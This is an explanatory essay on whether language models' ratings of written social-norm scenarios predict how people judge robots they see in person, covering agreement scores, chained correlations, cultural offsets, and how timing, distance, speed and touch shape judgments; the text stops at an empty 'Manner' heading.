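# Do Judgments of Written Scenarios Predict How People Judge a Robot They See?

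## What is being compared, and why the answer matters

A robot drives between two people who are talking, and both have to step back to let it through. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with one another, have used this scene to check whether language models have the social sense a robot would need. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to answer in text, and it is usually tested on text too. In the usual test, the model rates scenes described in a sentence or two, and people rate the same descriptions. An agreement score then measures how closely the two sets of ratings match across all the scenes. It is most often a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

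People who meet a robot, though, see it coming. They react to when it moves, how close it gets and whether it slows down, as well as to the fact that it went through. Someone who has a good agreement score and wants to put a robot in a hospital or an office therefore has to work out how much of that agreement will hold when people see the robot.

### The corridor case

The scene comes from *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), a study in which Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos of a robot succeeding, failing or breaking a social norm. The video list in their data release, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024), labels the two norm violations "conversation" and "distance". In a follow-up, *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (2024), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues gave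 language models a short description of each video. The description of this scene amounts to one sentence, in which the robot passes between two people in conversation and they have to step back to make room.

Now put the scene in an office corridor and let three robots act it out.

- The slow robot stops two metres away, waits until one of the speakers glances at it, and rolls through at half walking pace once they have stepped back.
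- The fast robot keeps its speed and passes so close that both people step back in a hurry.
- The apologising robot comes up at an ordinary pace, says "Sorry, I need to get past", and goes through as they step back.

The sentence describes all three robots equally well because it names only the *action*, meaning what the robot does, put into words. Each robot shows a different *execution* of that action, a way of carrying it out with its own timing, distance, speed, sound and gesture. Suppose that people in the corridor would rate the slow robot 5 on a seven-point scale of acceptability, the fast one 2 and the apologising one 4 (the numbers are invented). The sentence has one average rating, which cannot equal all three. A longer sentence could mention the apology, but the reader would still have to imagine the speed, the distance and the tone of voice.

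This action is touchy because people in conversation arrange themselves around a shared space. *Detecting socially interacting groups using f-formation* (2021), a survey of ways to find such groups automatically, describes the arrangement as three rings. The innermost, the o-space, is an empty area that the participants face and that only they can access directly. They stand in a narrow band around it, and outsiders belong beyond that band. The robot in the corridor drives straight through the o-space and pushes the two speakers out of their band.

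Two further things can vary while the robot does the same thing. The *medium* is the form in which raters encounter the conduct: text, picture, video, simulation, virtual reality or physical presence. The *vantage* is the rater's position towards the conduct. Someone who watches a recording is an outside observer, and a colleague at the coffee machine a few steps away is a bystander. The two speakers are the people the robot has to deal with, and their feet are at more risk than the colleague's. *Observed conduct* is robot behavior that a rater has seen or undergone, in any medium and from any vantage, rather than only read about.

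### Why researchers ask about written scenes

A *vignette* is a short written description of a situation and an act, which a person or a model then judges. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, trace the method in sociology back more than five decades. Robot researchers have adopted the method but use the word more loosely. Lee, Sakashita and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Vignettes*, also count pictures, sound recordings and videos as vignettes. When asking whether text and video lead to the same judgments, it helps to use the word only for text and treat the others as different media.

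The main attraction of scenario studies is their low cost. Researchers don't have to build, program or supervise a robot, and participants can answer from home. Lee and colleagues paid participants 6 dollars each for about 25 minutes, even though they used an elaborate kind of scenario, the interactive vignette, in which participants could move around a simulated room.

Vignettes also allow tight control. To find out what Austrians consider a fair income, Steiner and colleagues invented employees who differed in gender, education, experience, industry and parental leave. Two genders and three levels of each other factor gave 162 combinations, and the researchers could estimate how each factor affected the answers. A researcher studying robots can likewise change only whether the two people in the corridor are talking or just standing there, and attribute a difference in average ratings to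 that change.

Safety is another reason to use scenarios. *Creating and administering video vignettes*, a paper on how doctors communicate an uncertain diagnosis, argues that researchers can vary what the doctor tells the patient without harming anyone who is really ill. Similarly, researchers can easily describe a robot cutting off a person with a walking frame, but staging the scene would be hard to justify.

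Steiner and colleagues state that the results of one vignette experiment, with its particular factors, mode of presentation, questions and respondents, do not warrant conclusions about other settings or outcome measures.

Researchers usually use a vignette of this sort to get a *social norm judgment*, a rating of whether an act fits what people in that setting expect of one another. The wording of the question matters because researchers can ask what others in the situation would do (the descriptive norm) or what they should do (the injunctive norm). *Measuring young adolescent perceptions of relationships* applies this distinction to vignettes about gender equality. In the corridor case, people may well think that most robots would barge through the conversation and that none should. Participants in the survey behind that case instead rated what the robot should do *next*, with options ranging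 from apologising and explaining itself to carrying on without comment. A model's ratings could match people's on that question but not on whether the robot should have gone through at all.

### How a language model comes to choose a robot's acts

Roboticists use language models because the models already contain a lot of everyday knowledge. As Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues explain, a model can propose a plan of action without extra training for the task, which saves much of the manual work that older planning methods need. In a common arrangement, the robot's sensors supply images or a description of the scene, a written instruction sets the goal, and the model returns a list of named steps, such as wait, ask for permission, or go to the kitchen. The model therefore chooses the actions, and other software works out how to carry them out by turning each step into a path and wheel speeds.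 This division is less clear in some systems, where the model outputs motor commands directly.

The written instruction can contain little detail. In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2026), the basic version instructs the model to understand human behavior, infer intentions and plan "safe, smooth, and socially appropriate paths", but leaves the model to determine what counts as appropriate.

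*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) examines a decision much like the one in the corridor. For five days, the team ran a rubbish barrel on wheels through a university café. A researcher with a joystick drove it up to people whether or not they seemed free, and sometimes into a conversation. The team later showed the recordings to a vision-language model, which takes images or video frames as well as text. Whenever somebody's gaze shifted or the robot came within 1.2 metres of a person, the model received a two-second clip and had to choose whether to approach, leave or keep probing. That choice is about timing and distance, which a one-sentence vignette tends to omit.

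A model can also work as a filter. Another program proposes acts, the model rates a sentence describing each one, and the robot drops any that score too low. Agreement scores seem most relevant to this use, because the model does the same task as in the test. But the filter passes or blocks an act before anything has settled how the robot will carry it out, so if it passes "drive between the two people", it does so whether the robot will drive slowly or fast.

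The question has become a practical one because researchers now use language models in robots. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, found 86 peer-reviewed studies that did so, with robots that were physical or convincingly simulated. They call the research largely exploratory and report that set-ups and measures varied widely. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 550 simulated everyday scenes in which an agent could reach its goal with or without breaking an unstated norm, such as giving way or not interrupting. Without a reminder, the plans reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%. Compliance rose when the researchers named the general kind of norm and rose further when they spelled out the rule, so the models could often follow norms that they did not apply unprompted.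 However, no person watched a robot carry out the plans. The scoring was automatic and used only the list of planned steps, so a plan that includes "wait" would presumably pass whether the robot waited three metres from the people speaking or right beside them.

### From the score to the robot

The score alone does not support a claim about a robot. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) writes this for benchmarks in general as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports a wider inference I only together with assumptions A. Its procedure, taken from psychological testing, is to state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and limit the claim to what the evidence supports. For the robot, the inference is roughly that people will accept the robot's acts if this model chooses them. The assumptions form a chain of three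 links.

1. *The model matches people who read.* Given the corridor sentence and others like it, the model and human readers return similar ratings.
2. *People who read match people who watch or share the space.* Readers' ratings of the sentence agree with the ratings of people who see the robot pass on video, or who stand in the corridor with it.
3. *Those people's ratings match acceptance in practice.* Where people rate the robot's conduct well, they also put up with it day after day.

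An agreement score from text is evidence about link 1 only. The step from reading to seeing needs separate evidence, and general survey research offers little. Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer (2022) observed in *Vignette Analysis* that few studies had systematically compared written and visual formats, and that the findings were rarely clear-cut.

*Acceptance* means willingness to have the robot act this way again. It can show in ratings or in behavior, such as cooperating with the robot, avoiding it or complaining about it. Link 3 exists because ratings and behavior can differ. Someone may rate the robot 5 out of 7 and still avoid it by taking the other staircase from then on. In health research, *The Role of Type 2 Diabetes in Patient Symptom Attribution* describes this as an inherent limit of vignette studies, which capture intended rather than actual behavior. Behavior can also be hard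 to interpret. In the café, 42 of the 106 approaches ended with people putting rubbish in the barrel, and 64 ended with the robot moving on from people who showed no interest. In some of those 64 approaches, people may have disliked being approached, and in others they may have had nothing to throw away.

Three fairly high correlations in a row do not guarantee a high correlation between the first measure and the last. For example, the model's ratings might correlate at 0.8 with the readers', and the readers' at 0.8 with those of people who saw the robot, all over the same set of scenes. If the mismatches at the two steps are unrelated, the model should correlate with the people who saw the robot at about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Without that assumption, the two figures guarantee only a value between 0.28 and 1 (for two equal correlations r, the minimum is 2r² − 1). A third correlation of 0.8, between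 ratings and some measure of acceptance, lowers the estimate for unrelated mismatches to 0.51 and the guaranteed minimum to −0.35. The worst case is unlikely, but the correlation can fall below the estimate if the model and the readers agree mostly because both respond to the words "have to step back", while people in the corridor respond to speed.

That is the argument for a direct route, which leaves out the readers and compares the model's ratings with those of people who saw the robot. It replaces links 1 and 2, leaving only the step from ratings to practice. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues made both kinds of comparison, with similar results. In one experiment, GPT-4 and the human participants both judged written descriptions of behavior, and their ratings correlated at 0.83 on average, which is evidence for link 1. In the experiment with the corridor scene, GPT-4 was given text while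 the participants watched the videos, and the average correlation was 0.82. This second comparison is direct, and its result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that text is enough.

However, a person wrote those sentences after watching each scene and picking out the part that mattered. When a version of GPT-4 with vision worked from frames of the same videos and a transcript of the speech, the correlation fell to 0.57. Among other things, the model missed that the robot drove too close to people and forced them out of its way. The model dated from February 2024 and received only about eight still frames per video, so the drop is weak evidence about current models. The human judgments are also limited, whichever model is used, because all the participants watched on a screen as outside observers and none had to step back from the robot.

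## How to read an agreement score from written scenarios

An agreement score needs careful interpretation even as evidence about link 1, from the model to people who read the same sentences. A model may rank acts in the same order as readers do but still rate all of them too generously. It may also come close to the readers' average rating while matching few individual readers.

### How ratings turn into a score

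Agreement scores are based on items, each a written scene with an act to judge. Researchers usually average people's ratings of the act on a fixed scale. They often ask the model several times, because its answers vary from run to run, and average those answers too. Each item then has two numbers, one from people and one from the model.

Several scores can summarize these pairs. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs lie along a rising straight line. The Spearman rank correlation applies the same calculation to the items' ranks, so it is 1 whenever the model and the people rank the items identically. Some studies report R², which in a simple comparison like this is the square of the Pearson correlation (an R² of 0.89 is a correlation of about 0.94).

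The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the model's rating and people's, in points on the scale, regardless of which is higher. Averaging the gaps with their plus and minus signs gives the level offset, which is positive if the model's ratings are too generous overall and negative if they are too strict.

In the corridor case, suppose that people and two models rate five things the robot might do from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (fine), with these invented results:

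| What the robot does | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a pause and asks to pass | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Takes another corridor | 5.2 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Passes between them and apologises | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Passes between them in silence | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Sounds a horn until they move | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Model A rates every item one point too high, so its mean absolute error is 1.0. Both of its correlations are still exactly 1, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change their order or how closely they fit a straight line. Model B is off by only half a point on every item, so its mean absolute error is 0.5, but it swaps the top two items. Its rank correlation is 0.90 and its Pearson correlation is 0.94.

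Which model is better depends on how the robot uses the ratings. If the robot does whatever the model rates highest, only Model A picks the action people rated highest. If the robot may do anything the model rates 4 or more, Model B gets all five items right, while Model A allows the robot to pass between the speakers in silence, which people rated 3.6. Subtracting 1 from Model A's ratings fixes this, but only someone who has compared their level with that of human ratings would know to do it. A reader who sees only the correlation can't tell Model A from a model that matches people's ratings exactly.

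### Closer to the average than any participant

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, came closer to the average human judgment of 555 everyday scenarios than any of the 555 participants did. This result sounds as though it settles link 1.

The scenarios combined 37 behaviors, such as laughing, reading or talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as in church, on a bus or at a job interview. In January 2023, participants in the United States each rated 50 of the combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The team later asked GPT-4.5 to estimate, to two decimals, the average rating Americans would give each scenario. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the estimates.

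These estimates had an R² of 0.89 with the human averages and a mean absolute error of 0.68 points. The team then calculated the same error for each participant, meaning how far that person's ratings were from the group average. Every participant was further off than the model. Three other models, which the team tested in August 2025, came close to this:

| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants further off than the model | Same, with the model's estimates rounded to whole numbers |
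|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer one because participants could answer only in whole numbers. In the real data, too, a model can do better on ranking but worse on level, as GPT-5 had the highest R² of the four (0.91) but a larger average error than GPT-4.5.

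The comparison with individuals is less impressive than it sounds because the model had to predict the average rating, while each participant gave their own. Someone who thinks cursing in a bar is perfectly fine will differ from the average without having made a mistake. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is, so each rating is also a kind of estimate. Their argument is plausible for reading in church but less so for matters of taste.

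A model also has the advantage of having learned from text by many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites a description of language models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", and a crowd's average usually beats most of its members at predicting another crowd's average. The difference in tasks does not fully explain the result. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a follow-up on the same scenarios, collected estimates from 320 people, and the six models in the study still clearly outperformed the average person.

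A model can have a small average error and still be far off on a few scenarios. People rated waving to a friend in one's own room 7.72 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 3.02. For reading in church, people's average was 6.43 and the model's estimate was 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people pictured a congregation reading hymns or scripture, while the models' answers reflected somebody reading alone during the service. All four models rated mumbling at the movies at least two points too low, perhaps because people took it as the considerate way to talk in a cinema. In the church and cinema scenarios, people seem to have filled in how someone would do the action, which the short descriptions didn't specify.

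The models also tended to be wrong in the same direction. Across the 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' signed errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. Averaging several models' answers will therefore remove only some of the error, and agreement among models is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

Finally, none of the 555 scenarios involves a robot, and quite a few describe behaviors that hardly apply to robots, such as belching, crying and chewing gum.

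### Written scenes about robots

People sometimes judge a robot differently from a person who does the same thing. Wachowiak and colleagues examined this difference in their text-only experiment, in which GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.83 with people's. The scenarios came from earlier work by de Graaf and Malle. In one, a robot nurse gives tea to a man with high blood pressure who has asked for a second cup of coffee. People had rated how desirable, intentional and surprising such behaviors were.

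On the same items, GPT-3.5 reached an average correlation of 0.66, and the smaller of two Llama 2 models reached 0.42. The researchers also reworded the items, in case GPT-4 had memorised the published ratings, and its correlation hardly changed, at 0.81. However, GPT-4 rated the desirability of robot behavior 1.3 points higher than people did, on a scale from −5 to 5. One of the items with inflated ratings described a robot tutor that gives a student an A, which makes her pass the semester. A filter that used GPT-4's raw ratings would have allowed acts that people had mixed feelings about.

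A second set of items contained behaviors that people had rated differently depending on whether a human or a robot performed them. The team tested whether GPT-4's ratings shifted between human and robot in the same way as people's did. The correlation between the shifts was 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprisingness. Some drop was likely because differences between two averages are noisier than the averages themselves. But GPT-4 also gave mostly the same score for humans and robots, which left little difference to correlate. This is a reason for caution in applying the 555-scenario result to robots, because a model's ratings can match people's ratings of an act without matching how those ratings change when a robot performs it.

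The 2023 version of GPT-4 is now outdated, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence uses choices instead of ratings. In *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Xdream Robotics, 100 people each read 40 of 210 scenes about a companion robot at home. For each scene, they marked which of the listed behaviors were appropriate and which were inappropriate, and picked the one they most wanted. The options included offering comfort, staying quietly nearby and going to the charging dock. GPT-5.6 Sol answered each scene under 16 different personality descriptions, and its most frequent choice counted as its answer.

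That answer matched a person's first choice 41.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for random picks. The person had marked it as appropriate in 81.5% of cases and as inappropriate in 11.7%.

A match rate of 41% is closer to the achievable maximum than it looks next to a correlation of 0.83. A system that always gave the most popular human answer to each scene would have matched 49.1% of first choices, and no system that gives everybody the same answer could do better on these data. When one scene came up twice, 43 participants repeated their first choice and 56 changed it, though a single repeated scene per person can't separate changes of mind from inattention. For a robot, the 11.7% probably matters more, because it means that about one time in nine the robot would have done something the person had explicitly ruled out.

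Scores based on averages leave out disagreement among readers. If half the readers rate an act 6 and the other half rate it 2, the average is 4, and a model that answers 4 has zero error even though no reader gave that rating. Giving the models different personalities did not reproduce the disagreement. With equal numbers of answers, people made 4.7 different choices per scene on average, while the seven models in the study made between 2.1 and 3.5.

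Accuracy against an answer key is another kind of score, and people may not agree with the key. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested whether models could use household norms to work out what somebody meant. For example, someone serving drinks who asks for "the mug" presumably wants the clean one. GPT-4.1 chose the key's object in 57% of 9,000 written scenes when it was given only the description. It did so in 99.6% when it was also given a formal version of the scene and a list of the norms. The researchers had generated the 9,000 scenes from 51 that they had checked with people, who chose the key's object and no other in only 31% to 65% of their answers, depending on the norm. Some of the answers counted as GPT-4.1's errors may therefore be ones that a fair number of people would have given.

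Other studies of "alignment" measure how much people approve of what the model writes. For *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues asked people in June 2023 to score short answers to 20 household situations, such as a guest asking about the family's finances. GPT-4's answers averaged 9.0 out of 10 for making sense and 8.2 for how much people agreed with them, about the same as answers written by humans. These scores don't measure whether GPT-4 can tell a good proposal from a bad one, which a filter has to do.

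People can approve of a model's replies without sharing its reasons. In *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection* (Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek, 2024), GPT-4 considered eight scenes where someone gave a robot an improper order, and it never ranked obeying among the best three of five replies. Its preferred reasons for refusing differed from the ones people gave, but people still tended to call its replies appropriate. Approval also varies with the kind of act. In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), people read model-written descriptions of a robot touching a person, and only 39% to 53% of their answers called the touch appropriate, depending on the cultures involved.

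Agreement also depends on what the model is asked. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) reports that models filling in standard questionnaires about conversations with a robot agreed with people on how engaged the person was, but not on how strange the interaction felt. A high agreement score for desirability is therefore little help in predicting whether people will find a robot creepy.

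### Too generous, too strict, and for whom

GPT-4 judged robots too generously, whereas more recent models tend to judge everyday human conduct too strictly. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to 2.5. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average. All four models' estimates were too low overall, by 0.19 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.64 for GPT-5.4.

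*Harctérre küldenénk az AI-t, de egyelőre még az emberi viselkedés alapvető mintázatait* (2026), a report in the newspaper Világgazdaság, describes a similar finding by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the World Bank. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 450 descriptions of someone breaking a norm. The models predicted disapproval, gossip and confrontation more often than people did, especially where people thought bystanders would do nothing.

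These studies differ in the models, the questions and whether a robot is involved, so it's hard to say why the direction of the offset changes. Because it changes, a rule of thumb such as "take off a point" can't correct a model. The offset has to be calculated for the model that will go into the robot, using human ratings of similar items on the same question.

Eriksson and colleagues also show how much a correlation depends on what is being compared. Within one society, a model can achieve a high correlation by rating acts that are accepted nearly everywhere above acts that are accepted hardly anywhere. When the team took one scenario at a time and tested whether the models predicted which societies accepted it more, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. The estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the surveyed ones. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi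 Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the four models reproduced the difference, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the United States came second for the fourth. The survey samples were not representative (about 70% students on average), but the students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full sample, so this is unlikely to explain the weak correlations. A team with a good agreement score from American readers should collect some Turkish ratings before using its robot in Turkey.

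The choice of items has a similar effect. A high correlation is much easier to reach with acts that run from fighting in church to drinking water in a park than with acts that are all more or less acceptable. The narrower set has a problem called range restriction.

### Why two good links may not make a good chain

Suppose the score holds up, so that a model's ratings correlate at 0.82 with readers' ratings, and that readers' ratings correlate at 0.70 with those of observers who saw the robot do the same things. Multiplying the two correlations gives 0.57, but as with the earlier pair of 0.8s, the correlation between model and observers could be far from the product. Here it could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.98.

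To see why, we can rescale each set of ratings to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We call the rescaled ratings M for the model, R for the readers and O for the observers. The correlation between any two sets is then the average, over all items, of the product of the two ratings. We write r12 for the correlation between model and readers, r23 for readers and observers, and r13 for model and observers.

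The model's ratings can be split into a part that follows the readers and a remainder E, which is uncorrelated with the readers and rescaled in the same way:

M = r12·R + √(1 − r12²)·E

The observers' ratings split likewise, with a remainder F:

O = r23·R + √(1 − r23²)·F

Now multiply M by O for each item and take the average. The products of R with E and of R with F average out to zero, since the remainders are uncorrelated with the readers. What is left is

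r13 = r12·r23 + √((1 − r12²)(1 − r23²)) · rEF

where rEF is the correlation between the two remainders. It can be anything from −1 to 1, so r13 must lie within

r12·r23 ± √((1 − r12²)(1 − r23²)).

With 0.82 and 0.70, the product is 0.574 and the square root is 0.409, which gives the range from 0.17 to 0.98.

The remainder E is whatever sets the model apart from readers, such as extra leniency towards a robot that apologises. The remainder F is whatever sets observers apart from readers, such as a dislike of fast approaches. When E and F are unrelated, the correlation between model and observers is the product of the model–reader and reader–observer correlations. If the model rates acts that look worse in motion than on paper more leniently than readers do, an rEF of −0.3 lowers the correlation between model and observers to 0.45. If it rates those acts more harshly than readers do, an rEF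 of 0.3 raises the correlation to 0.70. Neither a model–reader study nor a reader–observer study can measure rEF, because that requires both the model's and the observers' ratings of the same items.

The bound guarantees a positive correlation between the model and the observers if r12² + r23² is greater than 1. With a model–reader correlation of 0.82, that requires a reader–observer correlation above 0.57. Below that, the model's ranking could in principle be uncorrelated with the observers' ranking, or even negatively correlated with it.

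The formula assumes that all three groups of ratings cover the same items. It can't combine a correlation from the 555 scenarios about people with one from a study of robot videos, because the two correlations describe different sets of acts. Small sets of items add further uncertainty. With 30 items, a Pearson correlation of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.65 to 0.91, even before it is combined with another correlation.

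Errors in scale points are easier to combine, provided that the items and the scale are the same. If the model's ratings differ from readers' by 0.7 points on average, and readers' differ from observers' by 0.9, the model's mean absolute error against observers is between 0.2 and 1.6. Differences in average rating add up. If a model rates acts 1.3 points higher than readers do, and readers rate them 0.5 points higher than observers do, the model rates them 1.8 points higher than observers do.

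## What a written scenario leaves out: timing, distance and manner

Readers and observers can rate the same act differently because observers see how the robot performs it, while readers have to imagine it. Before filming anything, a researcher can estimate how much the ratings could differ by listing what the vignette leaves readers to imagine. Experiments that varied how a robot performed a single action give some idea of which items on the list matter.

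### How to go through a vignette

The corridor sentence covers the conversation and the stepping back, but most of what the two speakers would notice is missing.

| Feature | In the sentence | Left to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The people are talking | Whether the robot waits for a pause, and whether it hesitates halfway |
| Distance | They have to step back | Where it stops, which side it comes from, how much room it leaves |
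| Speed | Nothing | How fast it drives, and whether it slows down near them |
| Sound and speech | Nothing | Motor noise, a beep, an apology and its tone |
| Gaze and gesture | Nothing | Where it looks, and whether it signals its path |
| Touch | Nothing | Whether it brushes against a sleeve or a foot |

The next step is to write down, for each row, the most and least considerate ways the robot could act that would still fit the sentence. If people would probably rate the two alike, the row can be dropped. If the ratings might differ by a point or more, the sentence doesn't give enough detail to determine the judgment. Some rows won't apply because of the robot's build. A rubbish barrel on wheels has no gaze, for example, but it can still come up behind people, as the one in the café sometimes did.

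Someone picturing a written scenario can easily stop at the first version that comes to mind. A simple remedy is to ask two colleagues to act out the sentence without conferring, because anything they do differently is something the sentence doesn't specify.

The verb needs checking too, because "rushes between them" makes speed part of the action, while "passes between them" leaves it open. Whether a feature belongs to the action or to its execution therefore depends on how the author wrote the vignette. Authors can move features into the text, but only up to a point. Few readers know what an exact speed such as "1.2 metres per second" looks like in a corridor, and language models also have trouble with such figures.

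### Timing

"The robot answers the visitor's question" could describe an instant reply or one that follows six seconds of silence. In *How Quickly Should a Communication Robot Respond?*, Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues (2009) varied this delay in conversations with a humanlike robot and found that people preferred a one-second delay to a faster or slower reply. This fits the "two second rule" of interface design, which allows a system at most two seconds to respond (Shiomi, Minato and Ishiguro, 2017, *Subtle Reaction and Response Time Effects in Human-Robot Touch Interaction*).

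Robots that run on language models can easily exceed that limit, because the model needs time to answer. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) tested remedies for such delays with characters in virtual reality. When a character covered a delay of 4.0 or 6.5 seconds with a conversational filler, the kind of thing people say while they think, participants rated its response time significantly better than when it stayed silent. Loading icons and sounds made no significant difference. Of the 54 participants, 35 ranked conversational fillers first.

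The fillers did not significantly improve ratings of engagement, discomfort, competence or willingness to interact again, though the averages were better with them. So changing how a robot carries out an action can improve ratings of one quality without much improving ratings of the quality that matters to a hospital or an office.

Fillers seem to work better with children. In *Conversational Fillers for Response Delay Amelioration in Child-Robot Interaction*, nine- and ten-year-olds met a humanlike robot that filled its delays with "um" or "hmm" and a thoughtful or acknowledging gesture. The fillers improved ratings of likability as well as speed. The gestures, the physical robot or the children's age could each explain why the effect was broader than in virtual reality.

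People can also interpret a delay differently. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) asked 140 people who had noticed a language model's delay what they made of it. About 45% thought it hardly mattered, and 31% took it as a sign that the model was thinking, which sometimes led them to expect a better answer. A technical problem was suspected by 14%, and 7% called the delay frustrating, worrying or disruptive. These people were not facing a robot. A robot that stands silently in front of two speakers for five seconds is also in their way, and they may find it harder to tell whether it is waiting politely or has crashed.

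Some acts need much finer timing. A vignette can say that a robot greets someone and shakes her hand, but an actual robot has to coordinate its voice with its hand movement. The review *Human-Robot Handshaking* (2021) mentions a study in which people found a lag of 0.1 seconds between the two acceptable.

The café recordings show that people can recognize a good moment for a robot to interrupt. Bu and colleagues had two researchers, each with more than 20 hours' practice at steering robots among the public, go through the footage in two-second steps. They marked when people's behavior gave the robot enough information to decide whether to approach. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. An encounter lasted 13.3 seconds on average, so a robot that acts a few seconds early is off by a substantial part of the encounter. A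 written scenario such as "The robot approaches a group at a table" leaves out this timing. The study didn't measure how much a badly timed approach lowers ratings, though, because the team did not vary the timing and ask people to rate the result.

### Distance, speed and contact

Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, count respect for personal space among society's unspoken rules. They group the influences on personal space into those of the person, the robot and the context, so no single distance stated in a vignette is right for everyone.

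In the café, people most often shifted their gaze to or from the approaching robot when it was about 1.2 metres away. Bu and colleagues point out that the anthropologist Edward Hall put the boundary between personal and social space at the same distance. The gaze shifts suggest that people may start to deal with an approaching robot only when it is this close, though discomfort may begin at a different distance.

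How much time a person has to react to an approaching robot depends on its speed. A robot 1.2 metres away that drives at 0.4 metres per second arrives in three seconds, which is enough time to finish a sentence and step aside. At walking pace, around 1.2 metres per second, it arrives in one second. A vignette that gives the distance but not the speed could describe either a comfortable encounter or a rushed one.

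A few centimetres can matter when they determine whether a robot touches someone. Hoffmann and Krämer (2021), in *The persuasive power of robot touch*, had 48 students talk about their studies with NAO, a plastic humanoid robot just under 60 centimetres tall. Each student kept a hand on a box in front of the robot, supposedly to measure skin conductance. The robot leaned forward and reached out four times as it spoke. It patted half the students on the back of the hand. For the others, it made the same movement with its arm slightly higher and touched nothing. The script was the same for everyone, and a hidden operator triggered the lines.

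During one of these gestures, the robot asked whether the student would be interested in a course in Business English. Of the students it touched, 17 of 21 (81%) said yes, compared with 10 of 21 (48%) of the others; the rest gave unclear answers. The phi coefficient is 0.35, conventionally a medium effect, but with so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in percentages runs from roughly 6 to 60 points. The touched students also reported feeling better during the conversation, by about half a standard deviation, and smiled or laughed at 55 of the 96 gestures, compared with 26 of 96 in the other group.

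On a five-point scale of how warm, humanlike and sympathetic the robot was, participants gave it an average of 2.90 with touch and 2.94 without. Somebody who had collected only those ratings would have concluded that the touch made no difference. Hoffmann and Krämer suspect that the ratings evened out because the robot amused both groups at the end of the conversation by pretending to check a watch.

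The researchers also left out a 49th participant, a woman who strongly avoided touch and rated the robot more negatively than the rest. Excluding her is defensible in a small experiment, but a robot that pats people in a hospital will eventually pat someone like her. Another student was frightened at first and thought, "Oh it is broken".

A vignette about a robot that "recommends a course, gesturing as it speaks" fits both the version with the pat and the version without it. Even a vignette that mentions the pat would not convey how it feels. Hoffmann and Krämer warn that watching touch in a video may differ from feeling it. Kunold's *Seeing is not Feeling the Touch from a Robot* (2022) takes its title from this contrast.

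Other experiments varied how fast a robot moved while touching someone. Hoffmann and Krämer describe one by Zamani and colleagues, in which a robot arm with a face on a screen patted people. Slow pats felt safer than fast ones, and pauses and force also affected the experience. In *Observing Touch from Video*, online viewers found stroking most pleasant at about 3 centimetres per second. The videos showed stroking by a human, robot or mannequin hand, or by a plastic tube.

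In a study of clapping games with the two-armed robot Baxter, Fitter and a co-author found that a faster tempo made the robot seem more energetic and dominant. Stiffer arms made it seem safer and less dominant, which few people would have guessed from a written description.

None of these results gives a good speed for a corridor. A robot that crossed a two-metre gap at 3 centimetres per second would be between the speakers for over a minute. The same speed can be gentle in one action and obstructive in another, so a reader who is told only the name of the action must guess what speed would be normal for it.

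### Manner

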